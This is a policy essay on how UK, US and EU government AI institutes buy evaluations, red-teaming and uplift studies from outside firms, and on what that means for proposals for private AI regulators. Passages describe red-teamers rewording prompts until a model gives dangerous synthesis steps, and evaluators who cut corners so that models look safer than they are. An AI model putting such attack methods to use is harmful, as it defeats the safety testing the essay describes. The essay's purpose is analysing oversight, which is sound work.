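# How government AI institutes use contractors, grantees and partners, and what this means for private regulation of AI

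## Government AI institutes, outside expertise and the proposal for private regulators

A government AI institute is a public body that tests advanced artificial intelligence models or advises on their risks. The first institutes were set up in late 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. Until then, this work had been done mostly by AI developers, the companies that train and release the models. The institutes hired their own specialists, but they also pay firms to build and run tests, give grants to researchers, and sign agreements with companies and nonprofits that involve no payment.

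How government AI institutes use outside expertise bears on who should regulate AI. One proposal would have government-licensed private organisations do much of the regulating, partly on the grounds that governments are short of the necessary technical skill. An institute that buys expertise from outside could be evidence for or against that view.

### The institutes and their powers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research directorate within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Its post *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the change of name, describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe the most capable systems are. It has no regulatory powers and tests models before release only with the developer's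 agreement. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compared its functions with those of the European Union's AI Office and found that UK AISI neither supports the application of rules nor investigates possible breaches of them. By then UK AISI had evaluated 16 models, while the AI Office, which does have those powers, had not yet carried out a technical evaluation.

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change is part of a White House campaign to replace the term "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). Its tasks have carried over. CAISSI is a research unit that reports to the director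 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, and companies work with it voluntarily.

CAISI's official mandate goes beyond testing. It is to be industry's main point of contact in the government, sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also helps industry write voluntary standards and assesses foreign models, such as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released for anyone to download in June 2026. It is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which makes it an awkward counterpart to the European office.

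CAISSI's place in the US government became less certain during 2026. In June, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency the leading role on the secure release of frontier models. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing such models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, described CAISSI as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research.

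The EU AI Office differs from both because it can compel companies to act. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, the Act empowers the Commission to evaluate these models, demand information and corrective measures from their providers, and apply sanctions. The office also develops tests and draws up codes of practice that spell out what the Act requires. Because it is both a regulator and a testing body, its evaluations may one day have to be sound enough to justify a penalty.

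Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore also have institutes, which all date from 2024 and are research or advisory bodies, not regulators. Several used existing organisations from the start. South Korea's is inside a state-funded electronics research institute, Singapore gave the role to a centre at Nanyang Technological University, and Canada runs part of its programme through CIFAR, a nonprofit that funds research. (The Canadian institute is also called CAISI, which caused some confusion while the American centre used the same initials.) Thurnherr and colleagues mention Japan, Singapore and the United States as partners in joint tests with the UK.

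### What the testing consists of

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. In one common computer security test, testers hide a short piece of text, the "flag", on a target computer and give the model tools to look for it. The model passes if it breaks in and returns the flag, so a program can score the result without human judgement. Other evaluations ask open-ended questions on subjects such as chemistry, and a second model grades the answers. These are cheap to run, but UK AISI needs specialists to write the marking scheme, and it checks the automatic grades against grades from human experts.

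Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail or misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. A chemist might spend several days trying to get a model to explain the steps of a dangerous synthesis, rewording the request each time it refuses. UK AISI sometimes gives its red-teamers a fixed scenario and sometimes only a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and lets them explore how much the model will help. Red-teaming examines a model in more depth than automated tests do, but it covers fewer subjects, and the testers usually try each scenario only once.

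An uplift study measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, compared with people who lack it. Researchers might give one group of novices a model and an internet connection, give a similar group the internet alone, and compare how well each group plans a laboratory procedure. The procedure has to be a harmless stand-in for the real thing, and someone has to show that it is a good stand-in. (CAISSI uses the term more widely, for experiments on how much AI raises productivity at work.)

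These methods require very different amounts of staff time and expertise. UK AISI planned to start with automated tests, which take a few days, and to go on to slower work only if the results were worrying. Tests with some manual effort take a week or two, and full red-teaming or an uplift study takes several weeks. An institute that works this way needs software engineers all year but virologists or nerve agent specialists only occasionally, often at short notice and before a release date that the developer has chosen. Even a well-staffed institute would have some reason to borrow such specialists.

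### Three ways of obtaining help

An institute that wants to know whether a new model could help an untrained person grow a virus can contract a biosecurity firm to find out. The institute specifies what the study must measure and by when, and pays the firm to deliver it. The contract settles who owns the resulting data and test materials. A careful institute secures at least the right to reuse them, and often the right to keep them secret. The firm is a contracted evaluator, which may design, run or interpret evaluations but owes the institute only the work specified.

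The institute could instead announce that it will fund research on biological risk and wait for proposals. A university group suggests a study, and the institute awards a grant if it likes the idea. The grantee receives public money, as the firm did, but it chose the question, usually keeps ownership of what it finds, and normally expects to publish. It also has fewer obligations to the funder, so if the study answers a slightly different question from the one the institute cares about, the institute generally has to accept this.

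An institute and an outside organisation may also sign an agreement under which neither pays the other. A nonprofit with a good set of virology questions might share them in return for the institute's comments, or a developer might open its model to government testers. The parties agree on the task, and each usually keeps what it brought. An organisation that works with an institute on these terms is a partner organisation. Officials use the word "partnership" loosely, so whether an arrangement with that name counts as an unpaid agreement depends on its terms. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), for instance, describes DualChem, a test from the AI company Scale that should help government agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry.

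In all of these cases, the outside body supplies knowledge or labour and the institute decides how to use it. The proposal for private regulators would give bodies outside government authority over AI developers, which none of these arrangements does.

### The regulatory market

The proposal comes from Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark. Clark was at OpenAI when they first published it and has since moved to Anthropic, so he has worked throughout for a company of the kind it would regulate. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), which first circulated in December 2019, set out the scheme. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) kept the same core and developed it further, and a law journal published a revised version in 2026.

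Under the proposal for private regulators, government first decides what regulation must achieve, without saying how. The required outcome may be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as keeping the public's confidence in road safety. Private companies and nonprofits then apply for a licence to regulate in that field. To get one, an applicant must show that its methods achieve the outcome. Government licenses several regulators so that they compete.

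Next, the law requires every company in the field to choose, contract with and pay one of these licensed private regulators. Companies may switch regulators but must always have one. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, checks that its clients meet them and can impose fines if the government authorises it to. It can also go beyond written rules. For example, a regulator of self-driving cars might use machine learning on data from the vehicles to spot driving that raises the risk of a crash, then require the manufacturer to assess it or even alter the software itself. Clark and Hadfield hope above all for inventions like this, which they call regulatory technologies.

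Government oversees the private regulators by measuring outcomes among each one's clients. For example, it might draw random samples of transactions from the banks that a regulator supervises and count how much money laundering got through. If a private regulator falls short, government can attach conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it. Government also has to keep the market competitive, perhaps by capping market shares and making it easy for companies to switch regulators.

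The proposal depends mostly on the audits. Private regulators are meant to compete on cost and efficiency, not on how far they achieve the public goal, because the licence sets the same required level for all of them. This works only if government can tell when a regulator is missing the goal. Otherwise a company can choose the most lenient regulator, a danger both papers identify.

Hadfield and Clark work through an example very close to what the institutes already do, which is red-teaming advanced models for their usefulness in making biological weapons. Government would announce a date by which every developer of such models must have a paid contract with a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group would grant the licences, at first applying only a general principle, roughly that the company's work must justify high confidence that a model does not help non-state actors produce certain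 agents beyond what they could already manage. The group would decide what "high confidence" means in practice, review the licensees often, and replace the principle with firmer requirements or metrics as knowledge improved. Hadfield and Clark name the nonprofit METR, Apollo Research and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific as examples of outside testers that developers already used.

The same red-teaming company could therefore do nearly the same laboratory work under either system. As a contracted evaluator, it would answer to the institute, which would pay it and read its report. If it were a licensed private regulator, the developer would pay its fee and have to follow its instructions, and government would check afterwards whether the results were good enough. That check would be hard at present. UK AISI wrote in its early post that the science was too young for independent evaluations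 to certify a system as safe, and the expert group would need to make a similar judgement about safety.

### What the authors say about expertise

Clark and Hadfield's argument for regulatory markets has several parts, and a well-staffed government institute would answer only some of them. One part resembles the expertise-gap premise, the claim that governments cannot obtain enough technical skill to regulate AI directly. People often summarise the whole case for regulatory markets as this premise.

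Clark and Hadfield write in their 2020 paper that the people who design public regulation mostly trained in the humanities and social sciences, and that "few with technical expertise come on board". Much of the knowledge about AI's dangers is in research laboratories, almost all of them inside companies. They also point out that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the entire budget of the US National Science Foundation was about $6 billion. They want a market that would draw some of the knowledge out of these companies. For example, they suggest that OpenAI's safety team could leave to form a start-up and sell regulatory services to the industry.

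The later paper's central complaint is a "technical deficit", which mainly means missing rules rather than missing staff. Canada's toy regulations limit how fast a flame may travel across the fabric of a soft toy held at 45 degrees, but no comparable rule specifies what a "robust" or "fair" AI system has to do. Somebody must invent the tests and thresholds, and Hadfield and Clark doubt that civil servants will, even good ones. They call recruitment a widely recognised obstacle, but argue that even if government hired top engineers, those engineers would still lack the incentives and support to develop new regulatory technology. "This is just not what the public sector is good at," they write. An institute full of excellent scientists would not by itself refute this claim, because it is about incentives and investment.

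Hadfield and Clark say outright that under their own scheme governments would need more in-house technical expertise to evaluate licence applicants and audit licence holders. They think a regulatory market might ease the problem of recruitment but would not remove it. They also discuss the government institutes, citing the UK's founding conviction that governments should provide publicly accountable evaluations and the Labour government's wish to put the British institute on a statutory footing. They observe that neither Britain nor the United States requires developers to use the tests that government bodies have built, and they expect that a regulatory market would improve on these arrangements and on the EU's.

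The premise is still worth testing, because the case for private regulators is much weaker if governments can get the skill they need. The institutes' purchases can be read in two ways. When an institute pays a biosecurity firm for an uplift study, government may have closed the gap in the ordinary way, much as a transport ministry hires engineers to inspect a bridge but still decides whether to shut it. Or the purchase may only confirm that the skill lies outside government, and that the officials who accept the study could neither have done it themselves nor say with confidence whether it was done well.

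## Deciding what to do in-house and what to buy

Which of these readings is right depends on what work an institute buys and what it keeps in-house. If it pays a laboratory to run an experiment and has biologists on staff who can judge the quality of the work, government still has the expertise that matters most. If it pays a firm to tell it what to worry about, it is much less clear that government still has that expertise.

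### Sorting the tasks

An institute's work follows a rough order. Staff first work out who might use an AI model to do harm and which steps the model would make easier, which is called threat modelling. They then build and run tests of those steps. If the results are worrying, red-teamers probe further and researchers may carry out an uplift study. Someone then has to interpret the findings, and someone has to advise ministers or, at the EU AI Office, decide whether to act against a company.

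Before buying any of this work, an institute can ask itself four questions:

- Does it need the skill constantly or only occasionally?
- Can it check the quality of the work on delivery?
- Does the work require secrecy or legal authority?
- How soon does it need the result?

The answers below are rough, and would differ somewhat from one institute to another.

| Task | Need for the skill | Check on delivery | Secrecy or authority | Time available | Sensible choice |
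|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling threats | Constant, with occasional specialists | Hard, since a missing threat leaves no trace | Often draws on intelligence | Months | Keep, with outside advice |
| Building tests | Constant for engineers, occasional for scientists | Fairly easy | Questions must stay secret | Months | Buy the scientific content |
| Running tests | Constant | Easy | Unreleased models | Days | Keep |
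| Red-teaming | Mixed | Easy if the attack works, hard if it fails | Unreleased models | Weeks | Do some of each |
| Uplift studies | Occasional | Partly possible | Depends on the stand-in task | Weeks or months | Buy the fieldwork |
| Interpreting results | Constant | Hard | Often secret | Days | Keep, with outside reviewers |
| Advising or deciding | Constant | Hard, perhaps for years | Legal authority in the EU | Sometimes hours | Keep |

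Tests are the easiest thing to buy. A firm can write 200 chemistry questions months before anyone needs them, and the institute can try them on models whose abilities it already knows. If the firm delivers the tests in a shared software framework, the institute's engineers can run them as often as they like. UK AISI released its own framework, Inspect, for anyone to use, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes and independent evaluators have adopted it.

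An institute can also easily check a contractor's test runs, because its staff can repeat a sample, but it has little reason to contract this work out. Every new model needs testing, the institute already employs the engineers, and the results are due within days. At CAISSI, the cyber team and the chemical and biological team develop, run and interpret evaluations themselves. They consult experts in government, at AI companies and at outside evaluators about methods.

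The need for secrecy is a reason to keep work inside government, though not necessarily inside the institute. In June 2026 the White House ordered the three agencies leading on frontier models to develop a classified process for measuring the models' cyber abilities. The National Security Agency's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Senator Ted Budd (2026) described these arrangements in a letter to two White House officials and asked them to keep the American centre involved and let it publish what it could.

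A private firm can do classified work if its staff have clearance, but the requirement leaves fewer firms to choose from. It can also prevent an institute's own specialists from seeing relevant intelligence. According to AISI's *Careers* page, the lower levels of British security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence, and the highest level usually requires ten. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes how this can stop newcomers to the country from sharing what they know in classified settings.

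### Why a contractor may cut too much

*The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), by the economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, explains why hidden quality matters so much. Its main example is private prisons. A contract can fix the number of beds and meals, but it cannot specify how well the guards should handle every kind of trouble. A firm that hires cheaper, less experienced guards keeps the savings and still meets its contract.

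In their model, a contractor working for a fixed price spends effort *e* on finding savings. The effort costs *e* and brings savings of *c(e)*. It also lowers quality by an amount worth *b(e)* to the government, which the contract cannot specify. The contractor's gain is *c(e)* − *e*, so it carries on until the last pound of effort saves exactly one pound:

c′(e) = 1

(The prime mark stands for the change from one more unit of effort.) The public also bears the loss of quality, so the best level of effort for everyone together is lower:

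c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

Savings become harder to find as the contractor searches more. If the search harms quality at all, the contractor will therefore search more than is best.

Suppose that an institute buys an evaluation at a fixed price, and the contractor spends e thousand pounds on finding savings. This saves the contractor c(e) = 20√e thousand pounds, but lowers the evaluation's value to the institute by b(e) = e thousand pounds. The contractor stops when spending another pound would save only a pound, which happens when 10/√e = 1, so e = 100. It has then spent £100,000 to save £200,000, and is £100,000 better off. But the evaluation is worth £100,000 less to the institute, so together they have gained nothing.

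The best level of effort solves 10/√e − 1 = 1, which gives e = 25. That effort saves £100,000, costs £25,000 and loses £25,000 worth of quality, so the joint gain is £50,000. The contractor earns another £25,000 by raising its effort from 25 to 100, which costs the institute £75,000.

A contractor can save money on an evaluation harmlessly by reusing old software. But it might also do harm by repeating each test three times instead of ten, or by spending two days instead of two weeks looking for the prompts and tools that bring out a model's full ability. The buyer may not notice, because a report that the model failed a task looks much the same whether or not the contractor tested it thoroughly.

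This kind of corner-cutting will also make models look too safe more often than too dangerous. If a red-teamer gets a dangerous recipe out of a model, the institute's chemists can read the transcript and check it, but if the red-teamer gets nothing, the institute largely has to trust that they tried hard enough.

An institute can make some of this visible. It can ask for complete logs, specify the number of attempts, and repeat part of the work itself. It might even give the testers a model with a planted weakness to see whether they find it. These measures let the institute price part of *b* in the contract. If it could price all of *b*, the contractor would stop at 25. Contractors who want repeat business also have a reason to be thorough, but only if someone is likely to find out when they are not.

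Hart, Shleifer and Vishny also see reasons to contract work out. In their model, public employees need approval to change how they work and receive little of the benefit, so they look for too few savings and improvements. A contractor that invents a better method can at least bargain for a higher price. The case for contracting is strongest where innovation matters a lot and hidden cuts to quality do little damage. AI evaluation is a hard case because the field badly needs new methods, as Hadfield and Clark stress, but a careless test could do great damage.

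The model probably describes public employees at these institutes less well than it describes those in prisons. People who take a pay cut to test AI models are presumably not motivated by a share of the savings. The spread of Inspect also suggests that a government team can invent things that others want.

### The buyer's own experts

All of these checks require people who understand the work well enough to know, for example, that three repetitions are too few and ten are enough, or that a harmless bacterium is a poor stand-in for the virus the government is worried about. Procurement officers can run a fair competition, but they cannot write these technical requirements or tell from the final report whether the contractor met them.

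Engineers at Britain's Ministry of Defence played a leading part in designing the country's earlier classes of nuclear submarines. In the 1990s the ministry cut its technical staff and gave a prime contractor responsibility for designing the Astute class, hoping to save money and pass the risk to industry. John Schank and colleagues at the research organisation RAND reviewed the programme in *Learning from Experience* (2011) and concluded that the ministry had given up too much of the expertise it needed to oversee the work.

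In 2003 the ministry and the contractor had to renegotiate. The ministry put in more money, and designers from the American shipbuilder Electric Boat came to help. The first submarine entered service about five years late. The ministry's weakness as a buyer was only one cause. The shipyard had also lost many of its skilled people during a long gap between orders, and a new computer design system caused trouble. But the case shows how hard it is to transfer risk to a supplier when the buyer cannot judge the supplier's progress and cannot do without the product.

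The faults in a badly run evaluation may never be discovered, or may be discovered only after somebody has misused the model, whereas those in a badly built submarine eventually become apparent. In-house judgement is therefore more important for an AI institute than for most buyers.

An institute also has a reason to keep some work in-house that it could buy more cheaply. Specialists who only read other people's reports lose touch with a field that changes every few months, and the best of them will probably leave for jobs where they can run experiments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call technical staff UK AISI's "most critical asset" and warn against spreading them across too many tasks.

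### How many people the institutes have

UK AISI is the best staffed of the three main institutes. In August 2025 it said it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The latest total, from the Civil Service job advert *Director AISI* (online in June 2026), is lower, at approximately 200 staff, of whom over 100 are technical. It is unclear whether the institute shrank or counted differently.

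The technical team seems to have grown a little. In July 2026 the institute's parent department, DSIT (2026), also put the team at over 100, and reported that the institute had tested more than 30 models, about twice the number Thurnherr and colleagues gave in 2025. AISI's *About* page lists its funding as £66 million a year. More may be coming, as the latest Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), but it is not yet clear how much of this will go to the institute.

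CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's, according to ABC News. Its careers page, last updated on 30 September 2026, listed all six of its teams as "not hiring at this time". It has also lost staff, and in April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. NIST, its parent agency, has shed more than 700 positions since Donald Trump returned to office, according to CyberScoop.

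FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a bill before the House would give the centre $20 million a year, and that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. The centre can also bring people in without giving them permanent jobs. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researchers, and one of the centre's teams takes research associates through the National Academies. These arrangements suit a specialist who wants to spend a year in government, but they do not give the centre a stable core of staff.

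In late July 2026, the unit of the European AI Office that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. A few days later, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The two figures can't be added to get the unit's new size, because McNeil does not say which units the new people will join, and some of them might already be among the 36.

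The AI Office had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that its safety and compliance units alone should have at least 200. In May 2026, Voss and four colleagues wrote to the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks.

The Commission expects to recruit about 40 more people on contract during 2027, if the budget allows, mostly for those two units. They will include lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technologists, according to *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (European Commission, 2026). Some of the operations staff may manage procurement and contracts, so the office evidently expects to keep buying. The new recruits' contracts last one year at first and six at most, which limits how much experience the office can build through them.

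None of these totals shows whether an institute has the specialists it needs. A team of 36 with two good virologists could perhaps judge a virology study, but a team of 100 with none could not. The UK figures suggest that its institute can probably act as a competent buyer in most fields. CAISI's position is harder to judge, and a hiring freeze is a bad sign for any organisation that needs to replace specialists.

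### Hiring problems as a reason to buy

The most obvious reason for an institute to buy expertise from outside is pay, because a contractor can pay its experts whatever it likes. In autumn 2025 the EU AI Office advertised salaries of between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at the leading AI companies could earn more than $1 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector.

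A contractor can also employ people whom the institute cannot. CAISSI hires only American citizens and the AI Office only EU citizens, although UK AISI accepts almost any nationality for technical jobs. A contractor may also already have the right people when an institute would need months to recruit them. Some candidates for the AI Office took other jobs while they waited. Candidates in this field normally start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

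These are good reasons to buy occasional work, but not work that an institute needs all year. A firm that pays three times the public salary will pass that cost on and add its overheads, so the government pays the market rate without keeping the person.

At least part of the difficulty of hiring experts into government comes from rules that government can change, and changing them may be cheaper. The Civil Service Commission, which normally insists on open competition for government jobs, agreed to let UK AISI appoint small groups of specialists without open competition. The institute had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report on how it used the exception. The Commission later increased the allowance and offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

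### Deciding on a biological uplift study

Suppose automated tests show that a new model gives good advice on growing viruses. The institute wants to know whether novices could act on that advice in a real laboratory, so it considers an uplift study using a harmless stand-in procedure.

The institute would need a teaching laboratory, safety officers, trainers and a way to recruit volunteers, but perhaps only once or twice a year, which is a strong reason to buy the study. Secrecy is manageable if the stand-in procedure is harmless and the laboratory never learns which dangerous procedure it represents, although the developer would have to agree to let outsiders use its model. The study requires no legal authority.

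Time is a bigger problem. If the developer allows three weeks of testing before release, nobody can find volunteers, train them and run the experiment in that time. The institute should choose a laboratory in advance and accept that the results may arrive after the release. Its advice before the release will have to rely on automated tests and red-teaming.

Quality is the hardest part. Suppose 20% of novices succeed with the internet alone, and the institute wants to detect a rise to 40% among those who also use the model. Each group needs about 82 people to meet the usual statistical standards of a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of spotting a real effect. A laboratory that recruited only 20 per group would save a lot of money, but would have roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting the rise. It could truthfully report that it found no significant uplift, and a minister might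 conclude that the model was safe.

An institute with a statistician would specify the number of volunteers in the contract. It is harder to specify how well the trainers should teach people to use the model, or how hard unmotivated volunteers should try. To check these, the institute needs the chat logs and a biologist who visits the laboratory during the study. It could also pay an agreed amount for each volunteer instead of one fixed price, so the laboratory would gain less from running a smaller or quicker study.

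The institute should therefore buy the laboratory work and do the rest itself. Its own staff should choose the stand-in procedure, set the size of the groups, decide before the study starts what result would count as worrying, and analyse the raw data. They should also find out whether the laboratory works for the model's developer. This would take perhaps two biologists and a statistician working part-time, a small fraction of the people in the study but enough to catch most problems.

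If the institute has no such people, it should borrow them from another part of government or postpone the study until it has hired them. If it expects to run a study every month, it should consider having its own laboratory team. If the stand-in itself would reveal something dangerous, a government defence laboratory should do the work, regardless of what a private one would charge.

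## Buying evaluations by contract in the United Kingdom and the United States

UK AISI buys through its parent department, DSIT, and the American centre buys through NIST. Both publish contract notices, which usually give the supplier and the value, and often the number of bids. These notices are good evidence of how much competition there was, but they provide little evidence of the quality of the work.

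### Three British routes

In an open competition, the department advertises the work, publishes a specification and the criteria for marking bids, and lets any firm apply. DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations*, a 2024 call for help with chemical and biological tests, seems to have been an open competition. The institute may get bids from good firms it didn't know, but its staff have to write a specification that outsiders can understand and then read every bid.

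A call-off is quicker because the government has already vetted the suppliers. Its central purchasing agency keeps a list of approved AI suppliers, called a dynamic purchasing system, which new firms can apply to join at any time. The department sends its requirement to firms on the list and signs a contract on standard terms. DSIT (2026) used a call-off for research on the risks of using advanced AI in critical national infrastructure. Bidding closed on 5 December 2025, DSIT chose the research organisation RAND Europe two weeks later, and work started on 5 January. The six-month contract is worth £348,959. But firms outside the list cannot bid, which probably matters most for university groups and others that have never sold to the British government.

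In a direct award, the department picks a supplier without competition and must give a legal reason, such as that nobody else could do the work. Under the Procurement Act 2023, it must also announce its plan before signing so that rivals can object. A direct award means that suppliers don't have to write competing bids and staff don't have to mark them, but it does not always save time. In 2025 DSIT announced a direct award to the Canadian research institute Mila 40 days before it could sign the contract. RAND Europe, which had competed for its contract, started work 31 days after the bidding closed, although bidders had needed time beforehand to prepare.

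The official forms make these routes easy to confuse. Eighteen suppliers bid for the £5 million contract that DSIT awarded to Rethink Priorities, but DSIT ticked the box for contracts awarded "without prior publication of a call for competition" because call-offs do not need a new public advertisement. The number of bids is therefore a better guide than the box to whether suppliers competed for a contract.

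### Eighteen bids for one contract

Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, signed its contract on 1 July 2025. According to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), the contract is for research and evaluations of what models can do in computer security and when they act on their own, to inform decisions about AI security risks. Small and medium-sized firms made 13 of the 18 bids, and Rethink Priorities is classed as one.

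DSIT gave an initial estimate of £2.5 million and a total value of £5 million, without explaining the difference. The larger figure might be a maximum, with room for the institute to order more work if it likes the first results, or the institute may have decided during the bidding that it needed more work. Either way, £5 million is the value of the contract and doesn't show how much has been paid.

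Quality counted for 70% of the marks, price for 20%, and social value (wider benefits such as training or local jobs) for 10%. The example below uses two invented bids to show the effect of these weights. DSIT did not publish its formula for marking price, so the example assumes a common one, in which the cheapest bid gets all 20 points and any other bid gets 20 times the cheapest price divided by its own.

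| | Invented bid A | Invented bid B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality mark, out of 100 | 85 | 65 |
| Price | £2.5 million | £1.75 million |
| Social value mark, out of 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Points for quality, out of 70 | 59.5 | 45.5 |
| Points for price, out of 20 | 14 | 20 |
| Points for social value, out of 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 79.5 | 71.5 |

Bid A wins by 8 points despite costing £750,000 more. Bid B already has full points for price, so cutting its price further would help only by lowering A's price score, and B would need a total price below £750,000 to win. If B's quality mark were 29 lower than A's, B could not win at any price, because 29 marks are worth 20.3 points and price is worth at most 20.

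Weighting quality heavily makes sense when the buyer will find it hard to check the work later. But the panel awards the 70 quality points for a proposal, and the temptation to cut corners that Hart, Shleifer and Vishny describe begins after the contractor has signed. The result also depends on how well the panel marks the bids. If it overrated B's proposal by 12 marks, B would win. An institute needs its own specialists in hacking and autonomy to mark 18 proposals on those subjects well.

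For more routine work, price can reasonably count for more. DSIT's *Pen-Testing (ITHC) Draw Down Contract for the AI Safety Institute* (2024) was for security checks on up to 20 of the institute's software applications a year. It drew 14 bids and went for £150,000. Price was the only listed criterion, and on price alone B would have beaten A. The testers had to follow an official standard, so the institute had less reason to pay extra for a better proposal.

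### Contracts with one bidder

In January 2024, less than three months after the institute opened, DSIT bought biological evaluations from FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, for £235,084. The evaluations were "tool-enabled", which presumably means the model could use software tools while answering. DSIT (2024) justified the direct award by saying that, for technical reasons, only FutureHouse could supply them. That may well have been true, or close to it, because few organisations had built such tests by then.

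DSIT gave the same reason in October 2025 when it paid SaferAI, a Paris organisation that works on AI risk management, to review the institute's risk assessment methods. DSIT (2025) recorded one bid of £63,542.92. The technical reason is less convincing here, because risk assessment is an old discipline with many practitioners, even if few of them know much about AI.

The contract's small size is a better argument for skipping the competition. If 18 firms had each spent £3,000 preparing a bid, they would together have spent £54,000 competing for less than £64,000 of work. It is also encouraging that the institute paid outsiders to examine its methods, though it would be more encouraging if someone other than the institute had chosen the examiner.

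The £720,000 award to Mila paid for the 2025/2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, not for tests. The report is a review of the science by a large group of experts, and UK AISI provides its secretariat. Mila was to recruit and pay the specialist writers, along with designers and proofreaders.

DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) gives the reasons for choosing Mila. Ministers had appointed the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the report, and DSIT wanted the writers to be accountable to him. It argued that only contracts through Mila, Bengio's own organisation, could ensure that accountability. Mila had also delivered the previous two reports. The choice of chair had therefore largely determined the choice of supplier, so the award is weak evidence that nobody else could have recruited a good team.

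DSIT has continued to make direct awards in 2026. In June, it gave Avella Security a short-term contract to keep providing security and programme support inside the institute, because the work could not wait (DSIT, 2026). Buyers commonly become dependent on contractors in this way. The existing contractor knows the systems and the people, and a replacement would need time to learn them, so the buyer extends the contract even if it might have found someone better or cheaper. An institute can reduce the problem by starting the next competition early.

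A direct award worth more than twice the Rethink Priorities contract went to the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to create a centre for developing new ways to test AI systems. DSIT announced the plan in January, in *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). The government's procurement website, Find a Tender, lists the contract at £10.5 million over four years from April 2026. Because the laboratory belongs to the government, the contract builds expertise within the state, though outside the AI institute.

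### What the British institute specifies

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model can attempt a whole attack, from the first intrusion to taking control. In January 2025 DSIT awarded a £999,600 call-off for ranges that resemble a company's network. DSIT (2025) asked the supplier for these things:

- a specification for a range that works with Inspect, the institute's testing software
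- tasks for a model to attempt in the range
- a working solution to each task, to prove that it is possible
- a program that grades the model's attempt in detail
- results from human testers, with an estimate of the expertise each task needs

DSIT also told the supplier not to try the tasks on any model that keeps logs, presumably to stop the answers leaking.

These requirements deal with much of the problem of hidden quality. An engineer at the institute can run the solution, check whether the grading program gives it full marks, and send back any task that fails. The institute's staff will find it harder to tell whether the network is realistic, but they can at least explore it themselves.

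The institute knew what it wanted because it had already tried the alternatives. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), Mahmoud Ghanem, who worked on the ranges, explained that people post solutions to public hacking puzzles online, so models may have already learned them. Most puzzles also each run on a single operating system and a very simple network. The ranges on the market suited either human trainees or the AI of the early 2020s. Ghanem suspected good ones were scarce because the people who could build them were busy defending real networks.

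By then the institute's engineers had also chosen a technical design of groups of virtual computers running on powerful servers. So the institute needed more people to build the ranges, and perhaps more experience in attacking company networks, but it did not need a contractor to define a good range. This is evidence against the strongest version of the expertise-gap premise, at least in computer security.

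AISI took a similar approach in biology and chemistry. It offered £950,000 for a supplier to write questions and marking schemes, and to have human experts answer and grade them. The institute would give detailed guidance for each item.

It also paid a company to recruit study participants. In August 2025 the American arm of Prolific, which recruits people for online research, won a £5 million contract against one other bidder. DSIT (2025) wanted participants for about 20 uplift studies, with an average of 200 people spending about four hours each, or roughly 4,000 people and 16,000 hours in total. Prolific would also supply people for 20 to 40 studies of how AI affects its users, most with about 1,000 participants.

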